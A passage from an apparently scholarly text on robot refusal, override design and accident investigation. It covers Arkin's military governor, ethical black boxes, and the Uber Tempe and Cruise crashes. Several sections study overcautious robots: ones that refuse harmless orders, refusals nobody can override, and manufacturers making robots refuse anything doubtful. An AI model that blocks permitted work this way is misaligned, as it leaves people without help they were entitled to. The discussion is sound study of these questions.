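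Earlier robots mostly refused on the first two grounds. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, illustrate the fourth ground with robots that lack it. One follows a stranger down the street because the stranger asked it to. Another, on duty in the common area of a care home, leaves to help a resident in her room. When a contractor asks a third for one more floor plank, it tears a board off the neighbour's fence.

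Briggs and Scheutz combined the last two tests in one rule:

$$\text{obliged}(\varphi) \land \neg\,\text{permitted}(\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal $\varphi$ if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to decline. In their software, it was permitted to decline only if someone, including the robot itself, might be harmed.

They demonstrated the rule with a Nao, the small humanoid that Vanderelst and Winfield also used. The robot sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the person told it to walk forward near an edge, it answered that it couldn't because there was no support ahead. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised, "I will catch you." The robot accepted this and walked when the person gave the order again.

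The two refusals had different causes. The first time, the robot had already adopted the goal when its sonar checked for hazards and found no floor. The second time, it already had information about the edge, so the order failed the permissibility test.

The safety rule allowed for exceptions, and the promise to catch the robot met the conditions for one. The promise therefore wasn't really an override, since it changed the robot's information and left its norm alone. But the software accepted the promise without checking it, so someone who lied about catching the robot would get the same obedience without ever accepting responsibility for a breach.

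IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* pointed out that a robot which disobeys to protect itself has swapped the priority of Asimov's Second and Third Laws. Briggs and colleagues have a good reason for the swap, since the robot may not belong to the person giving the orders. If a malicious user orders it off a cliff, its refusal protects the owner.

### Which refusals a user may override

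In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) set out what should happen after a refusal. Their robot checks whether a request is feasible, safe, consistent with norms and efficient, in that order. Questioning every order would waste time, so the robot might run the checks only when something triggers them, such as a low battery or an order that interrupts another task.

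Every refusal must come with reasons, and the reasons must show why the robot could not have decided otherwise. What the robot owes the user depends on the ground for refusing:

| Ground for refusal | What the robot must give | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | A record of what it tried and what happened | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A safety analysis | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | A safety analysis | No |
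| Unsafe for the robot | A safety analysis | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | The norm, and the reasons the norm exists | Yes |
| Inefficient | Its other responsibilities and how they rank | In an emergency |

A user who wants to override a refusal must show that they have the authority and accept liability. If the refusal rests on a norm, the user must also argue the point in a structured dialogue. Slavkovik and colleagues don't specify what would end that dialogue.

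They defend the "yes" for norms by arguing that even autonomous machines are primarily tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to make one violate a norm. To do so responsibly, the person must understand that a violation will occur and assume liability for it. In one example, a passenger forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because they need to get to a hospital. In another, a passenger wants the same turn just to arrive sooner, and argues that the street is empty and has no cameras. The table lists both as illegal and therefore open to override.

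The paper also lets a user override an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, because that refusal is on ethical grounds. It ranks these examples by how acceptable it would be to disagree with the robot. Read literally, the ranking makes it more acceptable to insist on the phishing emails than on the hospital U-turn, which is hard to believe and may be a slip.

### What accepting liability can't do

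Slavkovik and colleagues explain why a user may not override a refusal that protects other people. Workers near an industrial robot can't consent to a risk the way its operator can. This is a good reason, but it applies just as well to the people who would receive the phishing emails, who haven't agreed to lose their savings. The only reason the table protects the workers and not the email recipients is that the workers' injury would be physical.

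Accepting liability can settle who pays, at least between the user and the manufacturer. It can also waive the user's own complaint if the user is hurt, but not anyone else's. A nurse who makes the care robot film a patient undressing may offer to pay for whatever follows, but the patient's privacy isn't the nurse's to give up. Money repairs only some kinds of harm, and the nurse may not have it. The patient also never agreed to the arrangement, so it shouldn't stop her from claiming against the hospital or the manufacturer.

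The table has a reasonable defence. The safety check comes before the check for norms, so an illegal act that endangers other people never reaches the lenient row. The illegal acts that do reach it include many harmless ones. A bleeding passenger would find it intolerable if nobody could make the taxi break a traffic rule. This is probably why Slavkovik and colleagues considered illegality less serious than danger to others.

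But the defence relies on the machine's perception, as Tesla's rolling stops did. If the taxi's sensors miss a cyclist, overriding the law removes the cyclist's protection just when the safety check has failed. A check for physical danger also won't detect fraud or a loss of privacy.

A more consistent table would sort norms by whom they protect. Users could override a norm that protects only themselves. If a norm protects another person, such as the patient, the robot would need that person's permission. Users could override a norm that protects the public, such as traffic law, only in an emergency. They could still order the hospital U-turn, but not the phishing emails.

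Even a user who risks only their own safety may not be able to consent. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent between people and robots, requires capacity and voluntariness as well as information. Slavkovik and colleagues' conditions require the user to understand the violation, but they don't address capacity or voluntariness. A man with dementia might insist that the robot leave him on the floor. A junior nurse might confirm an override because a manager is standing behind her, in which case the manager seems more responsible than she does.

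### Arkin's governor and responsibility adviser

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology had worked on the transfer of responsibility much earlier, for armed robots. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. Two parts of the resulting design concerned refusal. An ethical governor blocked unlawful attacks, and a responsibility adviser recorded who had agreed to what.

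The governor sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapons. Arkin didn't think it was enough for an attack to be permissible, so the governor let one through only if no prohibition applied and at least one rule for the mission required it. The prohibitions came mainly from the laws of war, and the requirements from the rules of engagement, a military's own instructions for a particular conflict.

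In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The mission rules required an attack, but the governor blocked it because attacking cultural property was prohibited. The scenario copied a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

In a second simulation, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched for a weapon and a release point, and found a combination that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Protecting the hospital was a hard constraint, but the software weighed civilian deaths against the target's importance and allowed more civilian harm for more important targets. Arkin's team described the scale it used for this as purely hypothetical.

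*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how the adviser worked before a mission. The operator entered their name, military ID number and date of latest training, and a server verified them. The operator then chose a mission that a commander had already approved. The adviser showed each obligation to use force, one at a time and in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator had to accept each one. It did the same for any prohibition that had changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator typed their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

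Before an override, the adviser would list and explain every prohibition that the attack violated, and the operator would tick them off one by one. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, would each send a separate coded message. The system would log the override and notify US military lawyers and international authorities. From then on, the robot would count as an extension of the soldier, and the operators would "accept all responsibility for their actions". One person could stop an attack, however, without giving an explanation.

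Arkin and colleagues combined the governor's decision with the operator's by an exclusive "or". Let $G = 1$ if the governor permits firing and $O = 1$ if the operator overrides it. The weapon can fire if

$$F = G \oplus O = 1$$

which happens when exactly one of the two is 1. The override therefore reverses whatever the governor decided, and this could be dangerous if an engineer implemented it literally. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator stops it, so both values are 1 and the weapon can't fire. The target then moves next to a hospital and the governor withdraws permission. Now $G = 0$, and if the operator's override is still on, the weapon can fire. The two-person rule ought to prevent this, but separate signals for "stop" and "fire anyway" would be safer.

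Arkin and colleagues meant the adviser to answer the accountability objection in Sparrow's *Killer Robots*. They replied that people can accept responsibility explicitly and in advance. They wanted whoever wrote the rules of engagement, and whoever translated those rules into code, to accept responsibility for their parts too.

This reply works best for overrides. An operator who reads that a target is a hospital, confirms it, persuades a superior to confirm it and then fires has chosen to attack a hospital. In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin said that deliberately removing the laws of war from a machine and then using it would be a war crime, with a clear line of responsibility. The reply is weaker for the signature before a mission, because the soldier who signs doesn't know what the drone will later mistake for a tank, and may not have been free to refuse.

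Sharkey objected that the governor was only a "back-end system". It depended on other software to tell a wounded soldier from a baby, and nobody had built that software. This dependence also undermines the adviser. If a drone classifies a school as a barracks, the governor detects no violation, so the operator gets no warning to override and the log records the attack as lawful.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias criticised the rules themselves in *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012). He cited rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin had quoted in a book. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects, but another made aircraft flying over enemy territory legitimate targets, which Matthias took to include airliners. Software like that now used to check SLEEC rules might find such a contradiction, but it couldn't address his other complaint,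 that the military writes the rules in its own favour and keeps the code secret. He wanted independent outsiders to build the moral software, under public control.

Fleischman, in *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, calls the whole project impossible because combat changes too quickly for anyone to describe every relevant aspect of it in advance. Fleischman also suspects that the project serves partly to ease the consciences of people who build weapons. Bellaby, in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly worries that a machine that seems to make its own decisions creates the illusion that its operators are protected from responsibility. A mandatory override screen would at least work against that illusion.

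Arkin and colleagues had few results with which to answer these objections. Their prototype covered the steps before a mission, but the override existed only as a design. In the one test they report, an experimenter posed as a new user, and the adviser displayed the right rules in two scenarios. The test didn't show whether real operators would behave differently. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system. Arkin and colleagues themselves thought it might be wise to leave out the override entirely, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

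### Paternalism, habit and mistaken refusals

Arkin later adapted the governor for health care, to help manage the relationship between a patient and a caregiver, according to an interview with Robohub. In that setting a refusal can seem paternalistic. Slavkovik and colleagues mention a household robot that won't bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic, and a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary. They argue that users should be able to override refusals that protect only themselves.

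The paper doesn't apply this consistently. In another example, a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go because the light is green, but a driver is running the red light. The table allows an override because the main danger is to the owner, but the text lists this case among those where the human should have no choice.

The two can be reconciled by asking what the user knows. The surgeon has already considered the risk, whereas the blind person doesn't know about the car and would almost certainly stop if they did. If the robot refuses and explains why, it corrects their mistake and barely limits their freedom. The user should be able to override the refusal once they understand the reason, but at the kerb there is no time for that. The alcoholic presumably knows about his drinking, so on this view the robot should give him the beer. When a robot refuses in order to protect someone else,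 the charge of paternalism doesn't apply.

Even a well-designed override screen can fail if operators confirm overrides out of habit. Suppose one order in every thousand is harmful, and a robot refuses 90% of the harmful orders and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it correctly refuses 90 and wrongly refuses 999, so only about one refusal in twelve is justified. An operator will soon notice this and start confirming overrides without reading them, and the robot's refusals will then prevent almost no harm.

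The best remedy is probably for the robot to refuse fewer harmless orders. If it wrongly refused only 0.1% of them, nearly half of its refusals would be justified, and the operator would have a reason to read them. Another remedy is to make overrides slow and embarrassing, as Arkin's two keys and message to the lawyers do. These measures suit a robot ordered to attack a hospital, but not one that works on a busy ward.

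Some evidence suggests that people take a robot's refusal seriously. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of coloured cans. The robot protested when ordered to knock down the red tower, which it had just built, but gave in after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before the robot gave in. A hidden human controlled the robot, and the participants met it only once, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people would respond to a robot that often refused their orders.

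The wording of a refusal can also matter. In a study with 58 people, Briggs and colleagues showed videos in which someone asked a robot either to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot responded with a mild question or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request, and liked the robot less after it. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet request. The study measured opinions of the robot, not obedience, but operators seem likely to ignore a robot that rebukes them over minor requests.

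Operators can also defer too much. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Fleischman recounts that the ship's combat system appeared to show a fighter descending to attack, and that none of the eighteen sailors and officers involved was willing to question the system. Fleischman puts more of the blame on a software error, which had given the airliner a label recently used for a landing fighter. Still, giving operators the power to stop a machine does little good if they never doubt the machine. Human Rights Watch (2012) likewise questioned how effective human oversight of armed robots would be.

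If users become liable whenever they override a refusal, a manufacturer can protect itself by making the robot refuse anything doubtful. A nurse who has to override the robot forty times a shift to do her job would then take on the manufacturer's risks. The manufacturer should therefore be held responsible for how often its robot refuses without good reason, and an override should count against the user only if the warning was specific and the robot's warnings are usually worth heeding.

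The robot may also be wrong. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that a robot with no fear for its own safety can hold fire when in doubt, where a human soldier might have to shoot in self-defence. That is a fair reply if holding fire is safe, but less so if other soldiers are under attack. Care robots often have no safe option. Refusing to act can leave a patient on the floor, just as the norm-keeping vehicle in the rescue simulation left people in the hazard zones.

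The most worrying refusals are those that nobody can override. Suppose that during a fire, the care robot refuses to push a patient's bed down a corridor because it has mistaken a coat on a hook for a person. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' table, the nurse can't override the refusal, because the robot has classified her order as dangerous to someone else. Her order wouldn't endanger anyone, so she needs to correct the robot's information, as the person who promised to catch the Nao did.

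A designer could allow corrections of fact even where overrides are forbidden. People may lie, so the robot should accept corrections only from those with authority and, where possible, have a second person or sensor confirm them. If the nurse is alone at night and the smoke has blocked the sensors, the robot should probably take her word and record it. If she lied about the corridor and someone got hurt, she would be at least as responsible as if she had openly overridden the refusal.

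## Recording and investigating what a robot did

Suppose the nurse says the corridor was empty, and a visitor with a broken leg says it wasn't. The robot's records, if it kept any, may be the best evidence of who is right. Without them, an investigator has to rely on the two people's memories and on examining a robot that may be working normally again by morning.

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed fitting every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This *ethical black box* would continuously record what the robot senses and its relevant internal states. They argued that the box would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore an essential part of establishing accountability and responsibility. Later evidence supports the claim about causes much better than the claim about responsibility.

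### How an investigation works

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adapts the methods that investigators use in aviation, railways and healthcare. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again. They gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and recommend remedies. For the analysis, the paper suggests drawing a graph that links each event to its causes. Investigators test a link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. The graph also includes things that should have happened but didn't.

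The paper analyses an imagined accident. Rose, an elderly woman, has a robot that should raise the alarm if she falls. She climbs on a chair, slips, and lies on the floor while the robot wanders around the flat. A neighbour eventually finds her. The recorder's data for the previous 24 hours show that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the sensors in her home. Its own sensors were also producing bad data, almost certainly because a cleaner wiped it with disinfectant every week, as the retirement complex required. The robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

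The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend six changes, including adding a backup connection and no longer using the disinfectant. They deliberately don't say whether the manufacturer, the complex or the cleaner was at fault. Accident investigators usually keep their work separate from assigning blame so that witnesses will speak openly, since a cleaner who expects to lose her job has good reason not to mention the disinfectant.

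Winfield and colleagues would put independent experts on the team, along with a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer know the most but also have the most to lose. In 2020, robot accidents had no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The researchers doubted that the regulators for care homes and workplaces had the necessary expertise, so Rose's family might have had to ask the manufacturer to investigate itself.

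### What the black box records

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a first draft of a standard for the recorder and invited comments. The recorder stores sensor readings, the commands sent to the motors, the positions the motors reached, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does.

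When a recorder's memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so a recorder that holds $n$ records and writes $r$ per second covers only the last $n/r$ seconds. At one record per second, covering a full day takes 86,400 records. Overwriting works well for a crash, because people know at once that they need the data. But a patient who learns after a month that her care robot filmed her undressing may find that the evidence is gone.

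The recorder itself could also breach her privacy. The draft has fields for camera images and sound clips, so a robot might store hundreds of pictures even if it never sent one to anyone. One solution would be to record when the camera was on, where it pointed and who received the video, without keeping the pictures. That would be enough to prove most breaches of privacy, but it would be less useful for working out how someone fell.

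The draft requires every recorder to hold contact details for a responsible person, which helps meet the EPSRC group's demand that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. The operator's name is optional, as is nearly everything in the operating records, including the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Some of this flexibility makes sense, because a robot without a gyroscope can't record gyroscope readings. But a manufacturer could comply with the draft using a recorder that stores little more than the time.

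The draft also specifies a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, which is a short code calculated from the record's contents. The checksum catches accidental damage, but someone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match, and the manufacturer may have the strongest reason to do so.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) calls for the recorder to also log the internal states of a robot's ethical governor, so that an investigator can discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This goal is realistic for a governor with explicit rules. If ALMI, the prototype care robot, left an unconscious man on the floor, the log could show that the rule about people who do not assent had blocked the call. The goal is much less realistic for a neural network, which doesn't work through a list of rules. A recorder can store all of the network's inputs and outputs without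 storing a reason that a person could read.

### Levels of transparency

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft of a broader standard on transparency. IEEE (2022) published the final version, IEEE 7001, in March 2022, and it is still active. It scores a system from 0 to 5 separately for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. The draft's levels for accident investigators, as they apply to robots, are cumulative:

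| Level | What the robot's designer must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

According to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, driverless cars had carried simple recorders whose data showed what went wrong but not why. A robot has to reach level 4 before its log covers why something went wrong.

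A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups. A user manual is enough for level 1 with users, so a manufacturer could truthfully call a robot compliant even if the robot recorded nothing. Winfield and colleagues say that claiming compliance without giving details would be misleading, and want manufacturers to state the level for each group. The draft leaves the choice of level to a separate assessment of the robot's ethical risks. In one example, a firm chooses level 3 for a hospital vacuum cleaner because the cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, a care robot that learns and has to choose between privacy and safety should be at level 4 or above.

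### A staged accident

In February 2024 the Bristol Robotics Laboratory staged an accident to test the recorder and the investigation process together, as Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played warehouse workers. "Paul" wore a powered exoskeleton that helped him lift boxes, and "Mike" supervised him. They argued and scuffled, and Mike fell and hurt his back. Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, but Paul denied it. Paul then went back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box fell on his face, and he later said the exoskeleton had stopped responding.

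Two volunteer investigators, who hadn't seen any of this, inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log. The recorder was meant to store twelve values once a second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the signals that activated the elbow motors, and the other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. An unplanned fault on the day left the log without the muscle-sensor data.

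In the log, every value dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost all power. The organisers had disconnected the power as part of the scenario. But a failed recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the team later suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

The investigators never found out whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested he hadn't, but without the muscle data they couldn't be confident. Even a complete log might not have settled the question, because a shove can take less than a second and could fall between two readings, and a man who pushes from the shoulder may hardly bend his elbows.

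The investigators made three recommendations. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton. A senior manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be mandatory. The exoskeleton should have a fail-safe so that a power failure can't freeze it under load. The employer would have to carry out the first two and the designer the third, but none of them settles who should be held responsible for Paul's injuries. Paul ignored good advice, but the exoskeleton also locked up when he needed to protect his face.

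This was a single exercise. The investigators found the log hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert and wished they had read it before the interviews. The manufacturer's founders helped plan the staged accident, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's representative in the interviews, so the exercise doesn't show what happens when a company doesn't want to cooperate.

### Tempe, 2018

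On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber had both designed the driving system and operated the car.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

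| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
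| 1.2 | 43 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency response |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver took the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also didn't account for jaywalking. Arizona law requires pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk to give way to cars, and the designers had in effect assumed that people would obey it. Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely.

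The delay was deliberate. The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking too abruptly. It then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but it did not alert the driver. After that second, it braked hard only if doing so within its limits would prevent the collision completely, not if it would merely make the collision less severe.

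Uber's reason was that false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reported the company's earlier explanation that it had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous because a car that stops suddenly in traffic may be hit from behind.

A rough calculation shows what the limits cost. When the delay began, the car was moving at $v = 19.3$ metres a second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ stops in

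$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed 26.6 metres to stop, which is too far. Police found that it could brake at an average of about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a stopping distance of 20.7 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but probably at a low speed instead of the actual 39 miles an hour.

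Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo ran the test on its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably too favourable. But Uber and Volvo made the two systems work together after the crash, which suggests they could have done so before it.

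The safety driver said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such activity, and records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided Herzberg or reduced the impact.

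It also found that Uber had made inattention more likely. The company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in autumn 2017. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the video. Those checks had still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. If the driver had been watching the road, or Uber had left the Volvo's automatic braking on, Herzberg would probably have lived. Asking whether she would have lived without a particular failure doesn't show how much blame that failure deserves, and the NTSB doesn't try to rank the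 failures by blame. Federal law bars anyone from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Critics see her as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she only partly controlled.

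### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

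The most detailed public account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise hired the law firm, which brought in Exponent, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over out of traffic after some collisions, and the taxi did so here. A side camera captured the woman's legs, which the software briefly detected but never identified or tracked. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

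The software misidentified the type of collision, then tried to pull the car over, as Cruise had designed it to do after a collision of that type. Pulling over is often sensible, because a stationary car can block an ambulance or cause another crash. But California law requires a driver involved in a collision that injures someone to stop immediately, and moving the car is especially dangerous when nobody knows where the injured person is. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision.

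The car recorded the incident properly, and Cruise had the video within hours. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. In meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff played the video but didn't mention the dragging, because they planned to let the regulators see it for themselves. A poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also showed reporters a clip that ended before the car pulled over, and its first written reports to NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, left the dragging out.

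The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it said the company had misrepresented safety information. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
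| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |

All three penalties were for what Cruise told the authorities, not for dragging the woman. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Ten months later, in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. A company-funded review can still be useful, and this one published many embarrassing facts, but it was most lenient on intent, where the company had the most to lose.

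### What companies have to report

Cruise's reports to NHTSA were compulsory. Since 2021, the regulator's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. NHTSA has amended the order several times, and the latest version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. This version covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in the conditions they are designed for, and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting by having the software hand over control just before a crash.

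The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA says that some less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into a monthly report, and that the amendments reduced the burden on companies and let it collect useful information more efficiently.

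Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the change to the reporting rules for driver assistance, under which companies no longer have to report a crash merely because the car needed towing. A crash can badly damage a car without injuring anyone or setting off an airbag, and engineers could learn a lot from it.

The order also applies only to crashes. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by its rolling stops, so it would have had nothing to report. Airlines and hospitals routinely investigate near misses as well as accidents, so a recorder can help before anyone gets hurt. Uber could have used the video of its drivers in the same way.

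UN Regulation 157, which European countries and Japan apply to cars that can keep themselves in lane without supervision, requires a recorder that logs when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. These records help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the car acted as it did. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents without assigning blame. They would have powers to obtain evidence, so they would depend less on companies volunteering it.

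Even in Tempe, the NTSB relied on Uber for most of the data, including a playback of what the software had detected. It could check some of this against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two sets of data matched on how the car had moved. But Volvo's recorders did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg, so nobody could check the most important data in the same way. A second recorder from a different company is still a useful safeguard, but few robots have one.

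### Who should have prevented it

A perfect log of the Tempe crash can show that only one person was in the car and that she looked down for five seconds. To say that Uber should have kept a second person in the car, someone must also decide what a company owes pedestrians when it tests unfinished software on a public road. Arizona had set few requirements, so there was no detailed rule to compare with the data.

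Good records make it harder to shift blame dishonestly. They disproved the safety driver's account of the tablet and showed that the Cruise taxi had moved again after it stopped. They also capture the operator's actions especially well, because cameras and sensors record what happens during the trip. The decision to remove the second employee was made months earlier, and investigators had to find it through interviews and company documents. An investigator who reads only the robot's log will probably put too much weight on the operator's conduct and too little on the designer's.

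The case of the nurse in the burning hospital has the same problem. The log can show that the robot refused to move the bed, that she told it the corridor was clear, and that it then hit the visitor. It can't show whether she lied or couldn't see through the smoke. It also won't contain the hospital's decision to leave her alone on the ward that night.

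## Who is morally responsible: designer, operator, machine or no one

Even with a complete record of what a robot did, deciding who deserves blame depends on what each person knew and could control.

Suppose a patient tells her care robot one evening to stop filming, but it keeps filming until morning, including while she undresses. In one version of this case, the robot works as specified. The firm decided that the camera should stay on until a nurse confirms a patient's request, so that a confused patient can't switch off her own fall monitoring. No nurse confirms the request that night. In another version, nobody wrote such a rule. The robot learned to ignore requests to stop because nurses on the ward had often switched the camera back on after confused patients turned it off.

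### The conditions for blame

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) sets out the usual account of blame. A person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could result from what they did.

Philosophers disagree about what control requires. If it requires an intention to cause the harm, almost everyone in the filming case is innocent, since nobody wanted that recording. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require only that the action came from the person's own decision-making, and that this decision-making could respond to moral reasons. On their view, the designers who chose to keep the camera running had control.

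Philosophers also disagree about when ignorance excuses a designer. Suppose a designer never considered that a patient might change her mind about the camera. Michael Zimmerman would blame the designer only if the ignorance resulted from something the designer knew was wrong, such as skipping a privacy review to save time. George Sher would also blame a designer whose ignorance came from settled attitudes, such as indifference to patients' privacy. Many design failures are oversights, so on Zimmerman's view even a simple machine could cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

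### Matthias's argument

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines which learn create such gaps. The argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator control by describing how the machine will behave. The operator is therefore responsible when the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer when it doesn't.
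3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, then, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. Giving up such machines is not a realistic option.

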